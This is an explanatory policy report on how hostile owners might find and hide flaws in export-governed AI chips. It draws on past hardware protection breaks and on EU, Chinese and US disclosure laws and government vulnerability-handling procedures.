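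Bounties might have more influence on server flaws, where the gap between broker prices and bounties is smaller. TrendAI runs Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers to attack fully updated products and then reports the flaws to the makers. TrendAI estimates that brokers pay 20 to 40 times as much as the contest for phone attacks. For hypervisor attacks, Crowdfense's price of $500,000 is only two to three times the $150,000 to $250,000 that the contest paid in 2024. A maker could close that gap, but a broker might then raise its price again.

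For governed chips, a higher price would mainly exclude small buyers. At the earlier figure of about $17,200 per freed chip, a flaw that costs $500,000 pays for itself after 30 chips, and one that costs $5 million after about 290. At the higher price, a smuggler with 200 chips would have to give up or share the cost, and sharing would mean more people knew about the flaw. An owner of 10,000 chips would still pay, or would spend the same money on its own laboratory.

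## How have other industries found flaws that device owners wanted kept?

Makers of graphics cards, game consoles, phones and television cards have all sold devices that the people holding them could profit from breaking. Most of the known breaks became public because the finders wanted customers, credit or a reward. A company with thousands of AI chips could profit from a flaw without wanting any of those, so flaws that owners keep secret would probably be harder to uncover in governed chips than these cases suggest.

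### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The nearest precedent is a limit NVIDIA put on its graphics cards. In early 2021, miners were buying up cards to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded people for running a particular calculation, and gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 on February 25, 2021. Its driver, the software that operates the card, detected the calculation and cut mining speed by about half. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced the limit together with a separate line of cards for professional miners. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, NVIDIA said the driver, chip and firmware would check one another so that owners could not remove the limit.

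The table shows how long it held. Speeds are shares of what a card could do without the limit.

| Date | Time since launch | Event | Mining speed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25, 2021 | | NVIDIA launches the RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| Mid-March 2021 | Under 3 weeks | NVIDIA mistakenly releases a driver without the full limit | 100% in some set-ups |
| Mid-May 2021 | 11 weeks | New RTX 3060 cards start refusing that driver | About 50% on new cards |
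| August 2021 | 6 months | The mining program NBMiner gets partly around the limit | About 70% |
| Early May 2022 | 14 months | NiceHash, a mining company, gets fully around it | 100% on most cards |
| May 19, 2022 | 15 months | NiceHash gets around most of the newest version | About 90% on two later models |

The mining limit on the RTX 3060 was first broken when NVIDIA mistakenly released a driver without it. The cards accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it (Smith, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, 2021). NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. It ran only on Windows, which the big mining farms mostly avoided. NVIDIA then made new cards require a later driver, but owners of older cards could keep using the faulty one (AnandTech, *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, 2021).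 It also extended the limit to newly made cards of three faster models (Windows Central, *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*).

Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day. If the limit halved that, bypassing it would have earned the owner roughly $900 more a year per card, well over the card's $329 launch price. A farm with 10,000 cards would have gained about $9 million a year.

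Two suppliers of mining software found the later bypasses of NVIDIA's LHR limiter. Law (2022), in *NiceHash Officially Cracks NVIDIA LHR Limiter On Windows, Linux Platforms*, credits NBMiner with the partial bypass. Cibean, in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, describes NiceHash's full bypass, and TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) covers its work on the last version of the limiter. Both took a small cut of their users' earnings, so they gained by giving the bypass to as many miners as possible. NVIDIA had no public bounty at the time, and would probably have struggled to offer them more than they earned this way.

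A large farm with its own bypass would have had no reason to announce it, so somebody may have privately broken the limit before the dates in the table. At least one group tried to sell a bypass. The hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal data from NVIDIA in February 2022, demanded that the company remove the limit, and then offered a bypass for $1 million. At the 2021 profit level, a farm with 1,100 cards would have earned that back in a year.

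Ethereum stopped using graphics cards in September 2022, four months after the full bypass. Leaving aside the faulty driver, a card bought at launch and used for mining until then would still have lost about 30% of its potential output. But an AI chip may be useful for five years, and a limit that lasted 14 months would cover less than a quarter of that time.

### Game consoles

Console owners break their machines to run their own software, play games made for other systems, or avoid paying for games. Each owner gains a few hundred dollars at most, too little to pay for a laboratory. The profit goes to whoever can sell one break to many owners, as Team Xecuter did from about June 2013 to August 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Notorious Videogame Piracy Group "Team Xecuter" in Custody* alleges that the group had more than a dozen members, including developers who exploited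 the flaws, suppliers who manufactured the kits and resellers around the world. The group also charged customers for a licence to unlock all the features of its software for the Nintendo Switch.

Team Xecuter advertised a kit for the Nintendo Switch in early 2018, before the flaw it probably relied on was public. The flaw was in the fixed boot code of the console's NVIDIA-designed main processor. It let someone holding the console bypass secure boot, and no update could repair the millions of consoles already sold. The researcher Kate Temkin told NVIDIA about the flaw, then published it in April 2018, earlier than planned, partly because others appeared to have it. Within months, Nintendo began selling consoles with a corrected processor. Team Xecuter then developed new kits for those consoles. After police arrested two of Team Xecuter's leaders in September 2020, other sellers copied the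 new kits.

Because the group sold kits, rivals could buy and study them, and investigators could trace the websites, payments and shipments. In February 2022 a court sentenced Gary Bowser, one of the principal salesmen, to 40 months in prison. According to PortSwigger's *Bowser's jury*, he also had to pay Nintendo $4.5 million on top of an earlier $10 million judgment. A chip owner who uses a flaw only in its own data centre sells nothing that rivals could study or investigators could trace.

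Sony tried to buy flaws before others could use them. It ran a private bounty programme from 2019 and opened it to everyone in 2020. PlayStation said rewards for critical PlayStation 4 flaws would start at $50,000. PortSwigger's *Offering a $50k minimum for critical PS4 flaws, Sony flashes more cash* notes that Nintendo and Microsoft capped rewards at $20,000. Sony's terms, as of October 2020, suit owners attacking their own machines better than the chip makers' terms do. They cover the console itself, and the only physical attacks they exclude are those on Sony's offices and infrastructure. Once Sony has fixed a flaw, the finder can ask to publish it.

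The right to publish matters to finders because other owners can then use the flaw on consoles that haven't installed the fix. Andy Nguyen, a Google security engineer who attacks consoles under the name theflow0, has reported several flaws this way. One earned him $10,000 on the PlayStation 4 and another $10,000 when it reappeared on the PlayStation 5, according to Vice's *Sony Reintroduced a PS4 Bug on PS5*. He reported a third in December 2024, again for $10,000, and published it about four months later. Wololo's *TheFloW discloses potential PS5 Kernel Exploit* (2025) defended the arrangement against owners who thought it let Sony buy up their flaws. In Wololo's experience, hobbyists had rarely collected even $1,000 for a promising exploit, and publication kept professionals interested in consoles.

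Owners have since offered larger rewards. In July 2026 FULU, a consumer-rights group, offered a reward for a way to install another operating system on an up-to-date PlayStation 5. Notebookcheck's *YouTuber offers $15K to bypass PS5 hypervisor* reports that donations raised the reward above $15,000. Sony soon paid more than three times as much for a flaw in the same layer of protection.

### A secret that AI ended

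In 2026 several people found the same PlayStation 5 flaw, and their agreement to keep it secret collapsed. The flaw was in the hypervisor, the software layer beneath the console's operating system, and could help owners run Linux. A hacker called Jordy found it with an AI model's help. According to NDTV Profit's *PS5 Hacker Reports Bug To Sony, Earns $50,000 And Sparks Backlash* (2026), Jordy says Nguyen had known of it since 2025 and kept it to himself. Nguyen asked Jordy to wait until after the release of Grand Theft Auto VI on November 19, so that owners could update their consoles, play the game and still use Linux.

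Jordy agreed, but another researcher soon found the same flaw, also with AI. Jordy then reported it to Sony and received $50,000. "If I and another person can find it with LLM, so can someone else," Jordy told IGN (Tom's Hardware, *Hacker awarded $50k bounty for reporting bug to Sony*, 2026). Sony fixed the flaw on October 21. Nguyen stopped working on PlayStation Linux, and other hackers attacked Jordy online.

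In September Jordy had about two months to wait. Sony pays the first person to report a flaw, so if the chance of someone else reporting it first was 40%, silence would have cost Jordy $20,000 on average. Rediscovery can end a secret by accident, and the risk of it also gives everyone who knows about a flaw a reason to report it before the others do. This incentive depends on finders being free to claim the reward. Engineers who find the same flaw inside one company aren't racing each other unless one of them is willing to defy the employer.

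Several other console protections failed in the same period. A jailbreak called Relapse appeared in September 2026 and worked on almost any PlayStation 5 that had not been updated in the previous week or so. Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation* notes that some new games required later firmware, so owners had to choose between playing them and keeping the jailbreak. On October 19 a developer called Gezine demonstrated a hack of newer firmware but kept the method private. Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026) suggests, based on one of Gezine's comments, that Sony might hear of it first. Hackers also used AI to jailbreak the Switch 2 that month, as GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbroken for the first time thanks to AI* reports. That jailbreak is lost whenever the console shuts down, and Vice's *Nintendo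 Switch 2 Jailbreak Surfaces Online and Allows Mario Kart World Mods* adds that it does not give full control.

Keys and code that can't be changed after manufacture are a worse problem for makers. At the end of 2025, someone reportedly leaked keys that Sony builds into the PlayStation 5's processor. The leak makes the start-up code easier to study, though it does not break the console. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* says Sony can replace the keys only in consoles it has yet to make.

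Microsoft's Xbox One lasted much longer. In March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen presented the first major break of the original model, more than 12 years after its release, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived, Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026). The break is a physical attack on the fixed boot code, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) reports that Microsoft cannot patch it. Good design deserves some of the credit, but a break was also less valuable because Microsoft let owners run their own software in a developer mode and many of the console's games were available on ordinary computers. The 12 years are therefore weak evidence of how the design would have held up against someone with a lot to gain.

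### Phones

Phones are a looser comparison, since the person holding the phone is often a police officer and its owner wants the flaw fixed. But the police, like a chip owner, have the hardware in hand and want its flaws kept secret. The Israeli company Cellebrite and the American company Grayshift built businesses on unlocking phones for them. In 2018 Grayshift charged $15,000 for a tool that could make 300 unlocking attempts, or $50 each, and $30,000 for one with no limit. Grayshift could use a single flaw to make money from every police force that bought the tool, for as long as Apple did not know about the flaw.

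Apple raised its top bounty from $200,000 in 2016, when only invited researchers were eligible, to $1 million for anyone in 2019 and $2 million in late 2025, before bonuses. The largest sums are for remote attacks, but Apple also doubled its reward for breaking into a locked phone by physical access, to $500,000. That is five times the highest reward any big chip maker advertises, and it covers a kind of attack that chip makers mostly exclude. It would still not tempt an unlocking company with a hundred customers paying $30,000 each, but it might tempt one of the company's engineers.

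Apple can also make a secret flaw less useful without knowing what it is. In 2018 it made iPhones stop exchanging data through their charging port after being locked for an hour, which hampered unlocking tools regardless of the flaw they used. Leaked Cellebrite documents from April 2024 showed that the company could not yet unlock most iPhones running the latest software. Unlocking companies have to keep finding new flaws, and they lose access for months at a time.

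iPhones sold from 2011 to 2017 had a flaw in their permanent boot code that Apple's updates could not remove. A researcher known as axi0mX published it in 2019, after noticing a related repair Apple had made to other start-up code in 2018. Cellebrite then used the flaw in its own products.

Since 2020 Apple has also lent researchers special iPhones that let them examine the system without first breaking into it. The loans last a year and are renewable. By August 2023 participants had found 130 serious flaws, and the median reward was nearly $18,000. Participants must promptly report what they find, and Apple decides when they may publish, which led Google's Project Zero to stay out when the programme began. Someone who borrowed an AI chip on similar terms couldn't cut it open, because they would have to return it.

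### Television and bank cards

Satellite television companies broadcast to everyone and rely on a smart card in each receiver to unlock the channels a viewer has paid for. A large trade in pirated cards developed in the 1990s because one could save its owner hundreds of dollars a year. People who could not buy a subscription also had a reason to attack the system. Sky had no rights to sell subscriptions in Germany, and Star Trek fans there helped develop software that imitated its cards.

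In January 2001 DirecTV, an American broadcaster, sent out a signal that disabled pirated cards, about 100,000 of them by press estimates. It also kept replacing its cards with new designs, one of which cost it more than $25 million. In 2003 prosecutors charged a student with leaking that design, which he had come across while working for a company that copied documents for DirecTV's lawyers. Even so, no method of breaking that card seems to have been widely sold. DirecTV could keep replacing its cards because each one cost it only a few dollars and viewers with old cards lost their channels.

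Makers of chips for bank cards and passports pay accredited laboratories to attack the chips before they go on sale. The laboratory receives samples and design documents and spends weeks or months looking for a way to break the chip. A certification body, usually a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and decides whether to certify the chip. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, which could encourage leniency, but a laboratory loses its business if certifiers stop trusting it.

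Laboratories in Europe score each successful attack by the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and number of samples it needs, once for working out the attack and again for repeating it on another card. For the highest level of certification, the two scores must add up to at least 31 points for every attack that works. The second score measures much the same thing as *c*, the cost of attacking each additional chip in the earlier calculation, so a verifier could use this method to tell whether a flaw is fleet-wide.

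A closed European group called JHAS (the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup) keeps the tests up to date. Its members, who include chip makers, laboratories, certifiers and some card companies, share a confidential catalogue of attack methods. When a laboratory discovers a new kind of attack on one maker's chip, other laboratories can try it on competing chips. Nobody receives a bounty. The makers take part because they need certificates to sell their products and because they learn about attacks on their own and other companies' chips.

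The system has missed serious flaws. In 2017, academics led from Masaryk University reported that certified chips from the German maker Infineon had been producing weak keys for years, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024, the French company NinjaLab showed that someone holding a device with certain Infineon chips could extract a private key, which the owner of a governed chip would want to do. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Laboratories that share their methods may miss the same flaws, and 80 evaluations of the same code by similar teams are much weaker evidence of security than 80 independent attempts.

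### Why some protections lasted

Testing before sale seems to help most when the testers can act as a hostile owner would. Bank-card laboratories get sample cards they can destroy and inside information that an attacker might take years to collect. NVIDIA may well have tested its mining limit internally, but the limit first failed because of a software release mistake, which a laboratory examining the card would not have caught.

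Replacing devices fixed some of the flaws that testing missed. Banks reissue cards every few years anyway, and DirecTV could replace a broken design within months. Nintendo and NVIDIA could correct only the devices they had not yet sold. Sony can offer updates, and owners mostly accept them because they want new games. DirecTV viewers had a similar reason to accept replacements, since they wanted next month's channels. Owners of mining cards needed nothing further from NVIDIA, and owners of AI chips without a renewable licence would be in much the same position.

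Who receives the profit from a break matters more than the profit per device. Ten thousand console owners who each save $300 gain $3 million between them, but no single owner can justify spending much to find a break, so a seller has to find it and advertise it. The maker then learns from the advertising that its protection has failed. A bank card is an even poorer target, because the bank can set a spending limit and cancel the card when it notices fraud. The mining farms were the exception, because a large one could collect the gain from thousands of devices itself. Of all these owners, we would be least likely to hear about breaks the farms kept private.

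### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

Large AI chip owners resemble those farms but have far more to gain. If a secret flaw is worth $5,000 per chip per year, as assumed earlier, an owner of 10,000 AI chips would gain $50 million a year from it. A miner would have needed about 55,000 graphics cards to gain as much. The miner's incentive was stronger relative to the price of the device, but a laboratory costs the same for both, and the AI chip owner could pay for a much better one.

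None of these industries had to withstand an attacker with a state's resources. Rohlf acknowledged that the part of the iPhone that guards its keys had largely held up, but expected an adversary to invest far more in defeating export controls than anyone had invested in unlocking iPhones. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also cites iPhones and video games as evidence that much of the technology already exists, but estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden it against hostile owners. A bank-card evaluation assumes a highly skilled attacker, but not one with the resources of a national programme, which can devote years and thousands of chips to breaking one design.

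Replacement would also be much more expensive. Replacing 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, and a hostile owner would not volunteer to send them back. CNAS proposes a separate security module, which might be cheaper to replace if the maker could detach it from the chip, but the owner could then also attack the connection between the two.

The small number of AI chip owners could help a verifier. Sony can't inspect consoles in tens of millions of homes, but the largest stocks of AI chips are in a limited number of data centres, which inspectors could enter if an export licence or a treaty allowed it. A secret flaw might let a chip send false reports about its use, but inspectors could still see that a rack of servers was missing.

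## Whom does the law require to be told about a flaw?

A government can require disclosure instead of trying to outbid an owner or a broker. The European Union and China already require makers to report some flaws, and the Chip Security Act, which Eastland expects in this year's American defence bill, could add a duty to report tampering. But no rule now in force in the EU, China or the United States clearly requires anyone to tell a verifier that an owner is exploiting a flaw in chips it owns. The table shows who would have to be told under each set of rules.

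| What happens | EU, since September 2026 | China, since September 2021 | US, under the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent researcher finds a flaw | Nobody | Nobody, though the rules encourage telling the maker | Nobody |
| The maker learns of a flaw that nobody has used | Nobody | Industry ministry, within two days | Nobody |
| The maker learns that an intruder is using the flaw on someone else's chips | Cybersecurity authorities, within 24 hours, and affected users | Industry ministry, within two days | Commerce Department, if the final rule requires it |
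| The maker learns that an owner is using the flaw on its own chips | Probably nobody | Industry ministry, within two days | Commerce Department, if the final rule requires it |
| An owner finds a flaw in its own chips and has not yet used it | Nobody | Nobody, but the owner must repair it | Nobody |

### The European reporting duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, which would include AI chips. Most of the rules apply from December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are already using. This duty extends to products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, it also continues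 after a maker stops supporting a product, so it would cover old chips.

A maker must send an early warning, which can be very brief, within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. Within 72 hours of learning of it, the maker must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, along with anything it or its users can do about them. A final report, covering the flaw's severity and whatever the maker knows about the attacker, is due within 14 days after a fix or another mitigation becomes available. If the flaw is in code that can't be changed and nothing mitigates it, the 14 days never start, although the authorities can ask for an interim report.

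These reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the maker has its main EU base. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, that team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, though it may delay in exceptional circumstances. None of these bodies enforces American export controls. A US regulator or the inspectors of an AI treaty would learn of the flaw only if the maker or a European agency chose to tell them.

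### An owner who gives itself permission

The duty applies only to an "actively exploited vulnerability", which Article 3(42) defines as a flaw that a malicious actor is reliably known to have used "in a system without permission of the system owner".

Suppose a former employee of a cloud company shows NVIDIA that the company has altered the firmware on 10,000 licence-controlled chips and is running them without a licence. The evidence is reliable, and a regulator might well call the company malicious. But the company exploited the flaw in its own servers, so it had the owner's permission. On a plain reading of the law, NVIDIA therefore doesn't have to report the flaw, although it would have had to do so within 24 hours if a hacker had used the same flaw to break into the company's servers.

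The Act doesn't define "system owner", so some cases are open to argument. A thief acts without the owner's permission, and so does a customer who rents chips from a cloud company and breaks their meters. Smugglers are harder to classify, because they or their customers have usually paid for the chips and so are probably the owners, even if the export was illegal. A maker that leased its chips would still own them, and tampering by the lessee would probably meet the definition.

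A lawyer could also argue that the relevant system is the verifier's server, since it receives the false attestation and doesn't belong to the chip's owner. The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 gives this some support. It treats an online portal as part of a product if the maker developed the portal and the product needs its tokens to operate. A chip maker's licence server would fit that description. An owner who exploited a flaw in the server to obtain extra licences would be acting without the server owner's permission, so the maker would have to report the flaw. But an owner who disables the meter inside the chip may never access the server. And a server that accepts a false attestation may have no flaw, because it correctly verified a valid signature.

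Recital 68, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, is more favourable to the verifier. It describes active exploitation as a security breach "affecting its users or any other natural or legal persons", and a deceived regulator could be one of those other persons. But recitals only help courts interpret an EU law's articles and cannot override them. The same recital also exempts good-faith research that promotes the safety of "the system owner and its users", which again treats the owner as the party to protect. A court would probably keep the permission requirement.

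The Act's separate duty to report severe incidents may fit better, because it doesn't mention the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms a product's ability to protect the authenticity or integrity of important data or functions. An owner who makes a chip sign false statements has arguably caused such harm. But recital 68 describes severe incidents as ones that affect the maker's own development, production or maintenance, which weakens the verifier's case. SAFECode, an industry group, follows that reading and advises makers to consider whether attackers have reached their build systems or release channels. On this reading, the duty would apply if an owner stole the maker's signing keys, but not if the owner worked only on its own chips.

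No lawyer or official seems to have addressed the question publicly. Under the draft guidance, a maker counts as aware of an attack once a prompt initial assessment has left it reasonably certain. The draft does not discuss owners who exploit their own devices. The Commission published the final guidance on July 27, 2026, and law firms' commentary has mostly been about deadlines and what triggers them. The guidance isn't binding, so a court would make the final decision.

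The definition makes no difference for most secret flaws, because the maker doesn't know about them and the reporting duty doesn't require the maker to search for them. The definition matters when an informant or a smuggler's advertisement has already alerted the maker to a flaw.

Deleting the words about permission would create another problem, because a maker that learns of active exploitation must also inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The users of a governed chip are its owners, so the maker might have to warn the company it had just caught exploiting the flaw, and perhaps tell other owners that the flaw exists. Under the draft guidance, makers can keep sensitive details from the public but should share them with the customers concerned. Any rule for governed chips would need to let the maker tell the verifier before the owners.

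### Other duties in the European law

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, even if nobody has exploited it. A company that sells servers in Europe and finds a flaw in the NVIDIA chips inside them would have to tell NVIDIA. A chip maker that finds one in Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, would have to tell the project. But the rule would not cover some of the owners best able to find flaws, because a cloud company that builds servers only for its own data centres doesn't market them and so would not count as their manufacturer.

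Makers will also have to avoid selling new products with known exploitable flaws, subject to a risk assessment. The Act defines a flaw as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", and the definition doesn't mention the owner's permission. According to the draft guidance, a researcher's private report can make a flaw known, but a flaw that can be exploited only in a laboratory may not count as exploitable. Makers might use that exception to exclude flaws that require physical attacks. A verifier could answer that laboratory conditions are practical because a hostile owner has a laboratory.

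Anyone may report any flaw to a CSIRT or ENISA. A finder can ask a CSIRT to pass a report to the maker anonymously, which could partly protect an engineer who fears a dishonest employer. The Act offers such an engineer no reward and only encourages member states to protect researchers from prosecution and civil claims.

### China's two-day rule

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on security vulnerabilities in network products in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* still listed them as in force in June 2026 and showed no later changes.

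Under Chinese rules, a maker that learns of a flaw in its product must send the details to the industry ministry within two days, even if nobody has exploited the flaw. The deadline usually falls long before a fix is ready. The rules cover hardware as well as software. They apply to makers in China, but it is less clear how far they bind an American company that sells chips there.

The rules also cover "network operators", a term that Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, considers broad enough to include most companies. An operator must promptly check and repair flaws in its own systems, but doesn't have to report them. A Chinese chip owner that left a flaw in its governed chips unrepaired in order to evade American restrictions would arguably be breaking the rules, but the Chinese government would have little reason to enforce them.

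Article 6 of China's regulations, as quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only "encourages" people and organisations to report flaws to the maker. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* reported a stricter rule, that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government.

Chinese companies can face pressure to report flaws to the government even when the law does not clearly require it. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software, to the American foundation that maintains the software. The following month Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Alibaba had not made the software, so the two-day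 rule did not obviously apply. A Chinese company that finds a flaw in an American chip would have reason to tell the ministry even if Article 6 did not require it.

### A Chinese researcher with a flaw in an American chip

The rules also forbid people who find flaws from sharing undisclosed ones with foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds a way to make an NVIDIA chip report a false location. The researcher may tell NVIDIA, but not the US Commerce Department, which would rely on the location reports. The researcher also may not tell international inspectors based abroad or a co-author at a foreign university.

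Even the usual way of reporting a flaw to NVIDIA is legally doubtful. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel run their reporting programmes through Intigriti, a Belgian company and therefore a foreign organisation other than the maker. A lawyer could argue that Intigriti is only acting for the maker, but a cautious researcher would write to the maker directly and might have to give up any reward.

Researchers can't easily get around the ban by publishing, because they generally have to wait until the maker has a fix. To publish earlier, they must first assess the need with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries. A flaw in code that can't be changed after the chip is made may never get a fix. If NVIDIA then didn't want the flaw published, the researcher would have no simple lawful way to warn a foreign verifier.

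NVIDIA could also have to inform the Chinese government. If the two-day rule binds the company because it sells products in China, it would have two days from receiving the researcher's message to report the flaw to the ministry. The ministry would then learn how to defeat the location check well before NVIDIA could repair it, while the verifier might still know nothing. The rules allow the researcher to avoid this by not telling anyone about the flaw.

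### Sanctions and the case of Positive Technologies

American bounty rules exclude residents of comprehensively sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea, but not Chinese researchers as such. NVIDIA has publicly thanked researchers at Huawei Cloud for reporting flaws, even though the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019. The list restricts what others may export to a company, so a listed company can still report flaws to a chip maker, but the chip maker might need a licence to send unpublished technical details back.

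Treasury sanctions are stricter. In 2021 the Treasury sanctioned Positive Technologies, a Moscow security company with one of the most productive groups studying Intel's root of trust. Its researchers had reported a flaw in 2017 that could let an attacker run unauthorised code on the security engine in Intel processors. In 2020 they described another flaw in the engine's unchangeable boot code, and Intel told them it already knew about that flaw.

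On April 15, 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned Positive Technologies, alleging that it supported Russian government clients, including the security service FSB, and that Russian intelligence used its conferences to recruit. The company denied wrongdoing. Microsoft soon removed it from a programme that gives security firms early notice of flaws.

The sanctions generally prohibit Americans from dealing with the company, including accepting its services. American sanctions law exempts information and informational materials, which may cover a finished report. Helping the maker reproduce the flaw and test a repair looks more like a service, so a cautious legal department might tell its engineers not to reply to the company.

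Intel was still crediting Positive Technologies researchers in November 2021, when it named them as finders of another flaw, one that needed physical access to exploit, though they may have reported it before the sanctions. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unreported to Intel afterwards. If the Treasury was right about Positive Technologies' clients, Russian intelligence may also have been able to learn of the company's findings before Intel did. With a governed chip, it is risky to correspond with a finder who has links to a hostile state, but that finder may know about flaws that no one else will report.

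### American copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, which can include a chip's firmware. The Librarian of Congress has exempted good-faith security research, most recently in October 2024 for three years. The exemption requires researchers to work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator, and to use what they learn mainly to improve security.

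An academic who buys a chip can meet these conditions, but one who rents time on a cloud company's chips needs the company's permission, which a hostile owner would refuse. The exemption covers research but not supplying others with tools for breaking the lock, so it may be risky to share a working tool with another laboratory that wants to confirm the result.

An owner who studies its own chips to evade a licence would not be doing good-faith research, so Section 1201 might forbid the work. But the law would be hard to enforce against a secret laboratory, especially one in another country. Courts might also decide that a limit on how much a chip computes protects no copyrighted work, so Section 1201 would not apply to breaking it. In practice, the law is more likely to worry honest researchers, who publish under their own names.

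### Would the Chip Security Act close the gap?

The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required anyone licensed to export, re-export or transfer the chips to report promptly to the Commerce Department if they had "credible information" that someone had tampered with one. This improves on the European duty because it applies whether or not the owner permitted the tampering, and because the report goes to the agency that relies on the chip.

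Huizenga's June 2026 draft permits such a duty but doesn't mandate it, and requires the Commerce Department to seek public comment on which categories of people the duty should cover. These could be just exporters and chip makers, or could also include the foreign companies that operate the chips.

Both versions cover tampering with particular chips, and neither requires anyone to report a flaw. If an academic used a chip in an American laboratory to show NVIDIA how to defeat the location check, NVIDIA would have no evidence that anyone had tampered with an exported chip, and could say nothing until a customer was caught. The June draft lets the department demand information from anyone involved in designing or selling exported chips, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". The department might try to use that power to ask makers about known flaws, but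 a maker could object because the draft grants the power for keeping a record of where chips are and who uses them.

A duty on owners would require companies to report their own tampering. Few would comply, but those that stayed silent could be penalized. The draft treats a breach as a violation of existing export law, under which the maximum civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, that is $600 million. If the owner's secret is worth $172 million, as in the earlier example, that fine deters the owner only if the owner sees at least a 29% chance of having to pay it.

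Insiders could raise that chance. The Senate passed a separate bill in May 2026 that would give informants 10 to 30% of the fines collected for export violations, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. On a $600 million fine, an informant would receive at least $60 million, nearly 190 times the $320,000 the engineer in the earlier example needed. But the reward would come only from fines the government collects, and a company protected by a hostile state might never pay.

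## What do states do with the flaws their own researchers find?

Intelligence agencies look for flaws too, and the reporting laws leave them largely free to keep their findings secret. The United States and Britain each have a procedure for deciding whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw, and disclosure is the default in both. Officials designed these procedures for products whose users are at risk when a flaw stays secret. With a governed chip, the verifier is at risk instead, and it may be the same government that found the flaw.

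### How the United States decides

An American agency that finds an unpublished flaw is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which officials weigh the government's competing interests, or equities. The government set up the process in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The review board includes agencies that exploit flaws, such as the CIA, the NSA and Cyber Command, and agencies with more to defend, such as the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Under the revised charter of 2017, the Commerce Department also has a seat. Commerce enforces export controls, which makes it the likely verifier of governed chips, so it would learn of any flaw in them that went through the process.

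Under the 2010 charter, the agency that found the flaw describes it and recommends whether to disclose it. A secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision each year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign adversary are using the flaw.

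The board can also disclose a flaw only to selected parties. For example, it could warn export officials that a chip's attestation is unreliable without alerting the maker or the owners.

Lawfare's *Document* quotes the four groups of interests that the White House named when it published the 2017 charter: defense, commerce, intelligence and law enforcement, and international partnerships. Under the charter, the board considers, for example, what access an attacker would need, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. For an ordinary server, a flaw is less worrying if exploiting it requires physical access, and the case for disclosing it is weaker if nobody will install the fix. A board that reasoned the same way about a governed chip would tend to keep secret the flaws that hostile owners can use most easily.

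Agencies can keep a flaw out of the board's review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms, although they must report it to the board's chair and tell the other members how many flaws they left out. Zero Day notes that a seller would want such an agreement if it planned to sell the same flaw to other customers. A broker offering a root-of-trust flaw to several governments would therefore probably insist on terms that keep the flaw out of the review.

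### Thirty-nine disclosures

The government has published figures for only one year. The one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports that the process led to 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years and then reconsidered. Nobody tracks how many of the flaws the makers then fixed.

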